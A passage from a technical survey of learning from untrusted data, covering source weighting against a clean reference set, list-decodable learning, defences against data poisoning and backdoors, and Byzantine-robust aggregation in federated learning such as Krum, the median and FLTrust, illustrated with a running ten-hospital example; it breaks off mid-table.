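The agreement filter and FLEA both need an honest majority. Suppose the attacker controls six of the ten hospitals instead of two, and one type of tumour again appears in a tenth of all scans. The six compromised hospitals label every scan of this type "healthy" and leave the rest of their data unchanged, while the four honest hospitals label such scans "tumour".

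Now suppose that these growths are harmless, and that an attacker broke into the other four hospitals and marked the growths as tumours. The learner would receive the same ten datasets as before. Siding with the majority would now be correct, although it was wrong in the first case. No rule can be correct in both cases, because it must give the same answer when it receives the same data.

Knowing that exactly six hospitals are corrupted does not help. If all six submitted the same false labels, the learner could side with the smaller camp, but the attacker can submit those labels from only four hospitals and random labels from the other two, which leaves two camps of four. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, describe the same problem for a dataset that is half false, where the false half may look just like the real half except for its mean.

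Information from outside the ten datasets can break the tie. If a biopsy establishes what one of these growths is, it also shows which group of datasets labelled the whole type correctly.

### Weighting sources by their distance from clean data

Konstantinov and Lampert's algorithm relies on a clean reference dataset drawn from D, the distribution the model has to work on. Source i contributes mᵢ samples. The algorithm gives each source i a nonnegative weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1.

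1. Measure the discrepancy dᵢ between each source's dataset and the reference dataset.
2. Choose the weights that minimise Σ wᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ), where λ is a number that the learner sets.
3. Choose the model h with the lowest weighted empirical risk, Σ wᵢR̂ᵢ(h).

The reference dataset can take part as one of the sources, at distance 0 from itself.

The rule for the weights comes from a bound on the excess risk. Let Dᵢ be the distribution of source i, and let Radᵢ be the Rademacher complexity of H on that source. For losses between 0 and 1 and fixed weights, the learned model ĥ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ:

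R(ĥ) − min over h in H of R(h) ≤ 4 Σ wᵢRadᵢ + 2 Σ wᵢd(Dᵢ, D) + 6√(ln(4/δ)/2) · √(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ)

The first term measures how easily the class fits noise. Konstantinov and Lampert expect it to be similar for all sources, so they leave it out when choosing weights. It is an average over the sources, so adding sources does not shrink it.

The second term accounts for the error from training on data from distributions other than D. A model's weighted risk differs from its risk on D by at most the weighted average of the discrepancies. The factor of two appears because the argument uses this bound for both the learned model and the best one.

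The third term is sampling error, which shrinks as the weight is spread more widely. For ten hospitals with 1,000 scans each and δ = 0.05, it is 0.089 with equal weights and 0.28 with all the weight on one hospital.

The parameter λ balances the last two terms. As λ grows, the weights become proportional to the sample sizes, which amounts to pooling all the data. As λ approaches 0, all the weight goes to the closest source, so if the reference dataset is one of the sources, the learner trains only on that dataset.

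### Three sources by hand

Between these extremes, setting the derivatives to zero gives each source a weight proportional to mᵢ(c − dᵢ) if dᵢ is below a cut-off c, and zero otherwise. The cut-off is the value for which the sum of mᵢ(c − dᵢ)² over sources with dᵢ < c equals λ².

Suppose the learner has a reference dataset of 100 scans and two hospitals with 1,000 scans each. Hospital A has a discrepancy of 0.1 from the reference and hospital B has 0.6. Let λ be 7 and try c = 0.3, which excludes B:

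100 × 0.3² + 1,000 × 0.2² = 9 + 40 = 49 = 7²

So 0.3 is the right cut-off. The weights are proportional to 100 × 0.3 = 30 for the reference dataset and 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 for A. Dividing by their sum, 230, gives weights of 0.13 and 0.87. Each reference scan counts 1.5 times as much as one of A's, and B's scans do not count.

| λ | Reference | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 1 | 0 | 0 |
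| 7 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| no limit | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The method does not need an honest majority. If there were nine hospitals like B instead of one, the weights at λ = 7 would stay the same, because all nine would be beyond the cut-off.

Taken literally, the bound sets λ to about 4.4 at δ = 0.05. Konstantinov and Lampert instead choose λ by cross-validation, repeatedly holding back part of the reference data and checking which λ gives the most accurate model on the held-back part.

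### A weaker adversary

The bound covers a more limited attacker than the theorem for the agreement filter. It assumes each source draws its samples independently from its own distribution Dᵢ. An attacker may choose that distribution freely but can't look at the samples and then alter particular ones. The bound doesn't cover the strongest attacks in the previous section, which resubmitted a copy of an honest hospital's dataset, because a copy is not an independent sample.

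The bound also holds only for weights fixed in advance, but the algorithm chooses them after measuring the same data. The bound is therefore better read as motivation for the method than as a guarantee.

The earlier bound of 2s + 2ε for a dataset at distance ε from honest data still holds against an attacker who submits arbitrary data, with Σ wᵢdᵢ in place of ε and s calculated for the size of the reference dataset. Training on the reference dataset alone already has a bound of 2s, which is 0.46 for 100 scans and 1,000 models. The argument therefore limits the harm that bad sources can do, but does not show that using the other sources helps.

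### The experiments of 2019

Konstantinov and Lampert had better results in practice than this suggests. In their first experiment, a linear classifier had to tell positive customer reviews from negative ones, using data on 957 Amazon products. Each product was the target in turn, and the learner got 100 reference reviews of that product and 100 reviews of each of the others.

The weighted method had a mean error of 0.289, compared with 0.301 for training on the reference reviews alone and 0.312 for pooling everything. Three methods that took medians over separately trained models did worse than pooling, with errors of 0.325 to 0.329. The weighted method's gain over the reference reviews alone is small, given that it used 95,600 additional reviews. Nobody had tampered with those reviews, so the experiment tested the methods against irrelevant sources, not hostile ones.

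The second set of experiments used photographs of animals, and the task was to recognise one of 85 attributes, such as whether the animal is black. Konstantinov and Lampert split the images into 60 groups of 500, kept one group as the clean reference, and corrupted up to 59 others. They used six kinds of corruption, including shuffled labels, blurred images and swapped colour channels. The table shows in how many of the 510 combinations of attribute and corruption the weighted method was clearly better than an alternative, which means the gap in average error exceeded the sum of the two standard deviations over 100 runs.

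| Corrupted groups | Better than reference only | Better than pooling | Better than geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 505 | 115 | 32 |
| 30 | 487 | 370 | 338 |
| 50 | 442 | 468 | 504 |
| 55 | 325 | 479 | 502 |
| 59 | 0 | 484 | 497 |

In every other case in the table, the two methods performed about equally well. With 55 groups corrupted, the learner had only four clean groups besides the reference, and it still found and used them in most cases. With all 59 corrupted, it did as well as training on the reference data alone, which is the best one can hope for.

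None of the six corruptions imitated the reference data, as a careful attacker would.

### A short list and a few verified samples

100 reference scans allow only a rough comparison. With 1,000 models, an honest hospital can differ from the reference by 0.30 through chance alone. The false labels in the two camps' dispute change no model's error rate by more than 0.1, so the weighting method can easily miss them.

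But if the learner has already narrowed the choice to two models, one for each camp, it needs only one verified scan on which the models disagree. A random sample of 29 verified scans has a 95% chance of including at least one that shows the disputed growth.

Charikar and colleagues turned this idea into a general theory. They consider a single dataset in which only a share g of the samples is honest, possibly much less than half. In list-decodable learning, the learner may return a short list of answers, and it succeeds if at least one is accurate. In semi-verified learning, the learner also gets a few samples known to come from D and must return a single answer.

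A short list of answers can be enough because a false answer also needs support in the data. If a fifth of the samples are honest, the attacker can use the rest to build about four rival groups of the same size, each supporting a different answer. False data that resembles the honest data does little harm, and a group that differs a lot from it can be separated into its own cluster.

Learning with a few verified samples is closely related to producing a list of candidate solutions without any. Choosing from a list of L candidates takes roughly log L verified samples. Conversely, if q verified samples are enough to solve a problem, a learner without any can draw many random groups of q samples from the untrusted data and solve the problem once for each group. If a fraction g of the data is honest, one group is likely to be entirely honest after about (1/g)^q attempts.

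Charikar and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm that estimates a mean with an error of order σ/√g, ignoring logarithmic factors, where g is the fraction of the data that is honest and σ bounds the spread of the honest data in every direction. If 4% of the data is honest, the error is about 5σ.

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, show how small the honest share can become. They consider n items that are each true or false, such as whether a product is good, and reviewers who each rate r items picked at random. Honest reviewers get each rating wrong with probability p. A fixed number of verified items, independent of n, is enough to recover nearly all the true values if

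g > 1/(2 − 2p)^r

If each reviewer rates ten items and honest reviewers make no mistakes, the threshold fraction of honest reviewers is 1/1,024, so one in 1,000 is just enough. If honest reviewers have a 10% error rate, the threshold rises to 1/357.

The case p = 0 shows why. Any r items have 2^r possible combinations of ratings. If the honest share is above 1/2^r, the correct combination appears with frequency above 1/2^r, so some other combination must appear with frequency below 1/2^r, and the learner can rule it out. Doing this for every set of r items leaves only a limited number of substantially different solutions, and the learner uses the verified items to choose one. At the threshold, dishonest reviewers can make all combinations equally common, so the ratings contain no information.

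The number of reviewers has to be of order n^r, which is 10^20 for 100 items and ten ratings each. The fixed number of verified items is also large for the fast version of the algorithm, because it grows with 2^(2r), or about a million for r = 10. A slower method needs only a few hundred verified items, up to a constant factor, to get 90% of the items right.

The early lists for high-dimensional means also had a weakness. They were short, but even their best entry was inaccurate, and verified samples cannot improve the entries. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, proved that a longer list solves this for Gaussian data with unit variance in every direction. To guarantee an entry within ε of the true mean, the list needs a length of

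L = exp( O( ln²(1/g)/ε² ) )

and no method can do with substantially fewer. The number of verified samples needed is then of order (log L)/ε², whatever the dimension d. Averaging verified samples alone would take about d/ε². Ignoring constants, the untrusted data therefore reduces the number of verified samples only if d is larger than log L. With a quarter of the data honest and ε = 0.1, log L is about 190, so the method could help with 1,000 dimensions but not with 100. Its running time is prohibitive at that accuracy, since it contains a power of d that grows with log L.

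### Sources with different known risks

Sometimes a learner knows roughly how reliable each source is, for instance from past performance. In *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025) assume that each sample i is corrupted independently with a known probability ρᵢ. A small verified dataset is the special case in which a few samples have ρᵢ = 0 and the rest have ρᵢ close to 1.

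For estimating the mean of data that lie within distance B of the origin, they found the best possible expected squared error up to a constant factor. If n(t) is the number of samples with a corruption rate of at most t, the error is of order

B² × min over t of ( 1/n(t) + t² )

The learner can reach it by averaging only the samples with corruption rates up to the best t. Suppose the learner has 100 verified samples, 1,000 with a corruption rate of 1%, and 9,000 with a rate of 20%. In units of B², the verified samples alone give 0.01. Adding the 1,000 samples with the 1% rate lowers this to 0.001, and adding the other 9,000 raises it to 0.04. Using only verified data is therefore worse here than including the slightly risky samples, but better than using everything.

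Chaudhuri and colleagues also derive finer weights that fall steadily as the corruption rate rises and reach zero at a cut-off. Konstantinov and Lampert's weights follow the same pattern but depend on a measured distance instead of a known corruption rate. For Gaussian data in d dimensions, discarding all data with a corruption rate above a threshold is optimal only to within a factor of √d in squared error, and Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest that finer weights might close the gap.

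The rates need to be known only up to a constant factor. Independence is a stronger assumption, because someone who breaks into a hospital can corrupt all its scans at once. A good record is also little help in judging a source that an attacker took over yesterday.

### When the clean data is not clean

All these methods assume that somebody can supply clean samples. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, tested what happens when this assumption is slightly wrong by mixing some poisoned samples into the clean reference data that five defences use.

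| Defence and measure | Poisoned samples | Clean reference | Tainted reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: poison found | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.1% |
| MNTD: detection of backdoored models (50% is guessing) | 10 of 1,000 | 99.9% | 62.8% |
| I-BAU: attacks that still succeed | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| Neural Cleanse: attacks that still succeed | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| MW-Net: accuracy despite false labels | 20 of 100 | 91.2% | 81.8% |

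A single poisoned image made the frequency detector far worse than guessing. MW-Net, which gives less weight to suspicious training samples, was much less sensitive.

The discrepancy is also fairly stable. Changing one of 100 reference scans alters any model's error rate on them by at most 0.01, so no distance changes by more than that. This protects average accuracy but not accuracy on a particular type of scan. About ten of 100 verified scans would show the growth that the two camps dispute, and an attacker who changed six of those ten labels would make the false model look like the better one.

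People who check data by hand can miss most of the poison. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 annotators from three data-labelling companies to inspect sets of 1,000 small photographs, a tenth of them poisoned. The annotators missed about 8% of the poisoned images when only the labels were false, but more than 86% when the attacker had changed only the pixels and left the labels correct. Random guessing would have missed 90%. The test used only one collection of low-resolution images, and people may do better with others.

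Suppose 1% of a large image collection is poisoned in this second way. A random sample of 100 images then has a 63% chance of containing at least one poisoned image. If annotators with these error rates check the images first, the chance falls only to about 61%, so a defence as fragile as the frequency detector would still fail more often than not.

### Sifting clean samples out of a poisoned dataset

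Zeng and colleagues developed Meta-Sift to extract clean samples automatically. A model trained only on clean data should do badly on poisoned data, so Meta-Sift searches for a split of the dataset where a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other. Trying every split is impractical, so it gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient steps. It repeats this several times and keeps the samples with the highest average weights.

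Meta-Sift picked 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small photographs, without including a poisoned one under any of twelve attacks. It also withstood attackers who knew the method and added noise to raise the weights of their images. But it can reliably select only about 5% of a dataset, which is enough for a reference dataset and too little to train a good model on.

Meta-Sift assumes that poisoned samples are a minority, which is the assumption a reference dataset was meant to make unnecessary. No method of this kind can determine which of the two groups of hospitals to trust, because it has only the same ten datasets to work with. Sifting is useful when most of the data is clean and a defence needs a purer sample of it.

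Later methods have similar limits. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) describes a method that keeps the most credible 1% of each class. It kept only clean samples in 212 of 225 test scenarios, but let some poison through in the other 13. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to select a clean subset for defences that need one. The learner then has to trust CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

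A defence can also try to work without a clean reference. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) calls this setting the most practical but exceptionally difficult. Its defence trains a model to specialise in the backdoor, then uses that model to find and remove the poisoned samples.

### How much clean data, and of what kind

Recent detectors need few verified samples. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) used 22 CIFAR-10 images, 20 known to be clean and two known to be poisoned. It compares every training image with these 22 and removes those that resemble the poisoned ones more than the clean ones. Against three attacks that target a single test image, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average while removing less than 2% of the training data. It was weaker against four backdoor attacks, which still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time.

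The choice of clean images mattered more than their number. With two clean images from each class, the method wrongly removed about 200 images. When Han and colleagues picked the clean images without regard to class, it wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200. They did not test what happens if one of the "clean" images is poisoned. The method also needs two known poisons, and the annotators in the earlier study would probably have missed them.

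Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, detected over 99.5% of poisoned images on average with 30 clean examples per class. Their method tries to rebuild each image's internal features as a mixture of features from clean examples, and looks for deviations that many images share. It performed worse with very few examples, because they didn't cover the normal variation within a class. Thirty per class can also add up to many images to verify, such as 6,000 for a dataset of 100,000 images in 200 classes.

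A clean reference dataset can also mislead the learner. Konstantinov and Lampert's method treats the reference data as a sample of the cases the model will face. If all 100 reference scans come from one hospital with an old scanner, the learner gives most weight to hospitals with similar scanners. An honest hospital with a new scanner can then fall beyond the cut-off and get zero weight, the same as a hospital that hackers control.

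## Federated learning, where the server sees only updates

In federated learning, participants such as hospitals don't share their data, so the server can't compare a hospital's scans with 100 verified ones. The server has to evaluate each participant using the update that participant sends in each round.

If a hospital takes a single training step, its update is the negative gradient of its empirical risk at the current model. The server can therefore compare hospitals only at the model it just sent out, whereas the discrepancy covers every model in H. Two hospitals can have the same gradient at one model and different gradients at another. Suppose a model is a single number w with loss |w − y| on a value y, and hospital A's values are all 5 while hospital B's are all 9. If training starts at w = 0, both hospitals report a gradient of −1 until w passes 5. After that, A reports +1 and B still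 reports −1.

Looking at one model at a time also means the server doesn't have to search for the worst model, which is NP-hard even for linear classifiers. The comparison remains meaningful even for a network that can fit any labels, for which the discrepancy between every pair of hospitals is 1.

More seriously, an attacker can send updates that weren't computed from any data. It can behave honestly for 50 rounds, watch how the model develops, and then start inventing updates. Computer scientists call a participant that may do this Byzantine.

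### Invented updates and poisoned data

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) prove in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that, in some systems, poisoned data can do as much harm as invented updates from Byzantine participants. Some researchers consider such participants unrealistic, especially when trusted organisations run the machines. Poisoned data is a more plausible threat, since it takes only a fake account or a careless supplier.

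They study personalised federated learning, where each participant i learns its own model θᵢ and a shared model w ties these models together. The system minimises

Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ) + λ Σ ‖w − θᵢ‖²

Here Lᵢ is the total loss on participant i's data, and λ sets how strongly the system penalises distance from the shared model. In each round, participants report the gradient of their own penalty with respect to w.

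The theorem assumes that every Lᵢ is convex, that the learning rate is constant, and that a participant who supplies enough honest data always ends up with the model it wants, whatever the others submit. Under these conditions, an attacker can use false gradients that converge to steer w to a chosen target if and only if the attacker can use a false dataset to bring w arbitrarily close to that target.

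An attacker can turn false gradients into false data by finding a fixed local model that produces the limiting gradient, then labelling data with that model. With enough such data, the system learns that local model. Suppose each model is a single number, nine honest participants have so much data that their local models stay at 0, and the attacker wants the global model w to be 1. The best w is the average of the ten local models, so the attacker's must be 10. He can either report a gradient of −18λ in every round, which cancels the honest gradients at w = 1, or submit enough data labelled by the model 10.

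The theorem lets the attacker submit any amount of data, but a hospital in the running example has only 1,000 scans. The theorem also doesn't cover deep networks in general. Swapping two neurons changes a network's parameters but not its predictions, so a participant has no unique preferred model to recover. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that the result still applies to the last layer if the other layers are fixed and the attacker can produce inputs with any internal features he needs.

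The other direction needs no such conditions. Cao and colleagues point out that an attacker can always compute the update that a poisoned dataset would produce and send it. Invented updates are therefore at least as powerful as poisoned data, and they have usually done more damage to deep networks.

In a test on handwritten digits with ten honest participants, a single attacker could steer the shared model when the penalty was the squared distance, but not when it was the plain distance ‖w − θᵢ‖. The gradient of the squared distance grows without limit as the attacker's model moves away from the shared one. With the plain distance, the gradient never exceeds λ in length, so a distant model has no more influence on the shared model than a nearby one.

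### Four ways to combine updates

Robust aggregation uses the same idea to combine updates. It replaces the average with a rule under which a minority of participants can't move the result far. There are four standard rules:

- Krum selects a single update. If the server expects at most f corrupted participants out of N, it scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its N − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and uses the update with the lowest score.
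- The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the N reported values separately for each model parameter.
- The trimmed mean also treats each parameter separately. It drops a fixed number of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. The number dropped at each end must be at least the number of corrupted participants.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of plain distances to all the updates.

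Suppose five hospitals train a model with two parameters. Four are honest and send the updates A = (1, 2), B = (2, 2), C = (3, 1) and D = (2, 3), whose average is (2, 2). The fifth, X, is corrupted, and the server correctly assumes that at most one hospital is.

| Rule | X sends (12, −8) | X sends (2.9, 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (4, 0) | (2.18, 1.82) |
| Krum | (2, 2) | (2.9, 1.1) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
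| Trimmed mean | (2.33, 1.67) | (2.3, 1.7) |
| Geometric median | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

All four rules limit the effect of the outlier at (12, −8). Krum, for example, gives B a score of 1 + 1 = 2 and X a score of 162 + 200 = 362. If X sent (1,002, −998) instead, the average would move to (202, −198), but the results of the four rules would stay the same.

In the last column, X sends an update within the range of the honest ones. Krum now selects it, because it lies between B and C and has the lowest score, 1.64. The trimmed mean is nearly as far off as before, and the plain average does better than both Krum and the trimmed mean. The two medians don't move, but only because B happens to lie in the middle.

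### The rate for the median

Yin, Chen and colleagues analysed the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018). For the median, their error bound is of order

1/√(km) + α/√m + 1/m

The first two terms match the rate of the agreement filter against a fixed-set adversary. The third arises because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. Each hospital reports an average over m scans, and the spread and skewness of such averages both shrink in proportion to 1/√m, so the gap between median and mean is of order 1/m. For ten hospitals with 1,000 scans each, two of them corrupted, the three terms are about 0.011, 0.006 and 0.001 before constants. The third term exceeds the first only when honest hospitals outnumber the scans at each hospital. The trimmed mean avoids the third term, but the proof then requires gradients with few extreme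 values, and the server must know an upper limit on α.

The analyses of the median and the agreement filter both assume that most sources are honest and that all honest sources draw from the same distribution. Unlike the filter, the median uses only simple arithmetic on the gradients and needs no access to the data. But it requires a smooth loss, which rules out 0/1 loss, and every honest participant must report the gradient over all its data in each round.

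The two bounds also limit different quantities. The filter's theorem bounds the excess risk. For a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, the median's bound limits the distance between the learned parameters and the best ones. For a deep network, it guarantees only that training reaches a point where the gradient is small, and the model at that point may still be poor.

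The rate also leaves out the number of parameters, d. The spread of the whole gradient typically grows with √d, so the corruption term is of order α√(d/m). Tian and colleagues found the same penalty for rules that score sources one by one.

### Small deviations in the same direction

Attackers soon learned to avoid looking like outliers. The corrupted participants agree on a direction and all shift their updates that way, while staying within the normal spread of honest updates.

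The resulting error is small in each coordinate but adds up across the whole update. If an aggregation rule's result is off by 0.1 standard deviations in each of a million coordinates, the whole update is off by a distance of 100 standard deviations. Random differences between honest updates are larger than that, but they change from round to round and largely cancel, while the error the attacker causes stays the same.

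Cao and colleagues tested the older rules against attacks of this kind, including some designed to defeat a specific rule. They divided the small photographs of CIFAR-10 among 100 participants for one task, and 4,000 images of tissue from colorectal cancer patients among 40 for another. The data differed between participants, a fifth of whom were corrupted. The table gives error rates without an attack and under whichever of four attacks on overall accuracy raised the error most.

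| Rule | Photographs, no attack | Photographs, worst attack | Tissue, no attack | Tissue, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 16% | 90% | 10% | 64% |
| Krum | 54% | 90% | 24% | 95% |
| Trimmed mean | 24% | 72% | 10% | 55% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 25% | 82% | 11% | 47% |

Random guessing among the ten kinds of photograph gives a 90% error rate. Krum increases error even without an attack, because it discards all but one participant's update in every round.

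These tests favoured the attacker, who knew everyone's data and updates as well as the server's rule. Chen, Zhao and colleagues found that several such attacks were much weaker under practical constraints. But two of the defences, Krum and the trimmed mean, also had an advantage because they were given the exact number of corrupted participants.

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, measured the same defences against a newer set of attacks on CIFAR-10, with 10 of 50 participants corrupted. Under the attack that hurt each rule most, averaging lost 77 percentage points of accuracy, the trimmed mean lost 52, the median lost 38, and a version of Krum that averages several updates lost 22. FLTrust, which relies on a small clean dataset, lost 9.

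A simulation of 50,000 devices, where the server picked 500 at random in each round, showed a similar pattern. However, an attacker would have to take over 10,000 devices to control a fifth of the total, which is much harder than breaking into two hospitals.

Random selection can also leave the server without the honest majority that the median needs. If the server picks only ten devices per round from a large population in which a fifth are corrupted, at least half of the ten are corrupted in about one round in 30. With 500 devices per round, this practically never happens.

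### FLTrust

None of the four rules above can work without an honest majority. FLTrust, the method of Cao and colleagues, relies instead on the server's root dataset, typically 100 examples. Each round has five steps:

1. The participants train the current model as usual and return their updates gᵢ.
2. The server trains the same model on the root dataset, which gives the server update g₀.
3. Each participant gets a trust score, the cosine of the angle between gᵢ and g₀. The score is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The server replaces negative scores with 0.
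4. The server rescales every update to the length of g₀.
5. The server averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores, and applies the result to the model.

In the example with five hospitals, suppose g₀ = (1.5, 2.5). Hospitals A to D get trust scores of 1.00, 0.97, 0.76 and 1.00. If X sends (12, −8), the cosine between its update and g₀ is slightly negative, so its score is 0. The weighted average of the rescaled updates is then (1.88, 2.07), close to the honest average of (2, 2). If X sends (2.9, 1.1), its score is 0.79 and the weighted average is (2.03, 1.89). FLTrust doesn't detect this update, but its influence is small.

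The trust score counters false directions, and the rescaling counters false magnitudes. Both were necessary in tests on handwritten digits. When negative scores were not replaced, the error rate was 28% with no attack and at least 90% under every attack. Without rescaling, the error rate rose to 94% under an attack that multiplies updates by a large factor.

FLTrust judges client updates against the server update but leaves the server update out of the average. Including it with a trust score of 1 raised the error from 6% to 94% under an attack tailored to FLTrust, apparently because this gave too much weight to the 100 examples in the root dataset. Training on the root dataset alone gave an error of 21%.

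Under the attacks in the table above, FLTrust's error rose from 18% to at most 20% on the photographs, and from 10% to at most 13% on the tissue images. Against the tailored attack, it stayed about as accurate as averaging without an attack, even with up to 60% of participants corrupted on CIFAR-10 and over 40% on the tissue images.

### What the theory supports

Cao and colleagues also prove a theorem. It assumes a strongly convex loss, one training step per participant and round, and honest and root data from the same distribution. Write w* for the best model, γ for the learning rate and n₀ for the size of the root dataset. The theorem states that, with high probability and for any number of corrupted participants,

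‖w_t − w*‖ ≤ (1 − ρ)^t · ‖w₀ − w*‖ + 12γΔ/ρ

Here w_t is the model after t rounds and Δ is of order √(d/n₀). If the curvature of the loss lies between μ and L, then ρ is 1 − √(1 − μ²/(4L²)) − 2γL, minus a further term that shrinks as the root dataset grows.

Even if the bound holds, it doesn't show that federated training helps. The remaining error depends on the size of the root dataset, not on the number of honest participants, so the bound is no better than what the server could expect from training on the root dataset alone.

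The bound also can't be correct as stated. Take the loss ½‖w − w*‖², for which μ = L = 1, and suppose everyone is honest and has unlimited data. With a learning rate of 0.01, each round removes 1% of the distance to w*, but according to the theorem, it should remove more than 11%. The square root in ρ belongs to a standard result for one learning rate, μ/(2L²). At that rate ρ is negative, so the bound grows with every round.

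The claim about any number of corrupted participants fails for a simpler reason. If all of them are corrupted, the average consists entirely of the attacker's updates. Each update must be within 90 degrees of the server update to count, but it need not point towards w*.

Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, analyse a similar method, Grad-BANT, with a stricter score. Let u be the gradient that a participant reports, f₀ the loss on the trusted data and L a limit on its curvature. A step with learning rate γ moves the model from w to w − γu. The participant's score is

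⟨∇f₀(w), u⟩ − (Lγ/2)‖u‖²

The angle brackets stand for the inner product of the two vectors. The step is guaranteed to reduce f₀ by at least γ times the score. The server ignores every participant whose score isn't positive, so no accepted step can increase the loss on the trusted data.

Their theorem doesn't need a convex loss. In the simplest case, where the honest participants all have the same gradients, the average squared length of the honest gradient over T rounds is at most

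4NF/(kγT) + 2η₀

F is the gap between the starting value of f₀ and its lowest possible value, and η₀ is the largest squared distance between the trusted gradient and the honest one. With 60% of participants corrupted, N/k is 2.5, so training may take 2.5 times as many rounds as without an attack. More rounds don't reduce the second term, which shrinks only if the trusted data better represents the honest participants' data.

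In *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have the server turn each update towards a trusted direction instead of only changing its weight. They prove that the method converges for non-convex models even when honest participants' data differ and only some participants take part in each round.

### What the trusted data adds in practice

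All these guarantees depend on how well the trusted data represents the rest, and a server with good trusted data could simply train on that data alone. To test whether this would be enough, Shestakov and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 evenly among ten participants, six of whom flipped their labels, and trained a standard image network for 100 rounds. For comparison, they trained the same network on only the trusted images. The table gives accuracy.

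| Trusted images | Trusted images alone, best | Federated, best round | Federated, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.287 | 0.844 | 0.683 |
| 500 | 0.439 | 0.841 | 0.674 |
| 1,000 | 0.542 | 0.839 | 0.622 |
| 1,500 | 0.609 | 0.840 | 0.835 |
| 2,000 | 0.653 | 0.838 | 0.838 |

The paper's text gives federated results of 0.913 with 1,500 trusted images and 0.894 with 100, but the table it refers to has the lower figures shown here. With either set of figures, federated training does far better than training on the trusted images alone. The trusted images only have to show which participants to follow, and the four honest participants then supply about 20,000 images to learn from.

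Accuracy in the best round was about the same for every size of trusted set, but with 1,000 images or fewer, it fell sharply by the last round. A server could avoid this by stopping early, but it would need more clean images to recognise the best round.

Label flipping is also a fairly weak test. In a separate comparison with 60% of participants flipping labels, a method that clips and averages updates without any trusted set reached 0.897, better than Grad-BANT's 0.862. This is surprising, since no rule can distinguish an honest minority from a consistent false majority without outside information. That information may have come from the validation data that Shestakov and colleagues used to tune every method. When 60% of participants sent small coordinated deviations instead, the clipping method fell to 0.143, while Grad-BANT reached 0.539.

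FLTrust did much worse in this comparison than in its original tests. Its accuracy was 0.704 under label flipping and 0.100, the level of random guessing, under the small coordinated deviations. Even without an attack, it reached 0.767, compared with 0.82 in the original paper. In *FoggyTrust*, Rassou and Gonzalez (2026) built on code from one of FLTrust's authors and got only 0.533. They suspect that an undisclosed starting model or a preprocessing step explains the gap. FLTrust's published accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore hard to rely on, although Mouri and colleagues also measured an advantage over the older rules.

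A root dataset is easiest to get when an organisation has already trained a model centrally and wants to adapt it to private data. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) tested this case with a network that recognises ten kinds of sketches. Ten participants updated only the network's last layer, and the server kept 1,000 images from the central training as its root dataset.

When half the participants planted a backdoor, the model trained with plain averaging misclassified 31.3% of triggered images as the attacker wanted, compared with 4.0% under FLTrust. FLTrust also cut the success rate of label flipping from 12.6% to 0.8%, with no measurable loss of ordinary accuracy. FLTrust gave no protection when every participant was corrupted.

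### A skewed root dataset

Cao and colleagues measured the harm from an unrepresentative root dataset by keeping its size at 100 examples and varying the share from one class. The table gives FLTrust's error rates when a fifth of participants are corrupted.

| Share from one class | Photographs, no attack | Photographs, tailored attack | Tissue, no attack | Tissue, tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
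| Same as other classes | 18% | 20% | 10% | 13% |
| 40% | 18% | 27% | 11% | 14% |
| 60% | 21% | 68% | 13% | 89% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% | 13% | 89% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 89% | 89% |

Testing without an attack can hide the problem with a skewed root dataset. When 60% of the root dataset comes from one class, the tissue classifier has an error of 13% without an attack, which an operator might accept, but it does no better than guessing under attack.

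Leaving classes out of the trusted set also lowers accuracy. When the trusted set of 1,500 images covered only five of the ten classes, Shestakov and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at 0.828 but ended at 0.636. With two classes, it never exceeded 0.16. Changes in appearance did less damage, with accuracy of 0.831 for a trusted set of grey images and 0.761 for heavily distorted ones.

For the ten hospitals, how the 100 verified scans are chosen therefore matters more than how many there are. If a type of tumour appears in 1% of all scans, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. An honest hospital whose update mainly teaches the model to recognise that tumour may then get a low trust score.

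### Separate root datasets for different groups

One root dataset can't represent every participant when their data differ a lot. Rassou and Gonzalez divide the participants into groups with similar data. Each group's intermediate server runs FLTrust with its own root dataset, and a central server combines the groups' results. In the hospital example, hospitals with old scanners could form one group and hospitals with new scanners another.

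They tested this on CIFAR-10 with ten groups of ten participants, a fifth of them corrupted. Each group had its own dominant class, and its root dataset had the same skew. The table compares ordinary FLTrust with the grouped version, which used a plain average at the top level.

| Accuracy | FLTrust | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
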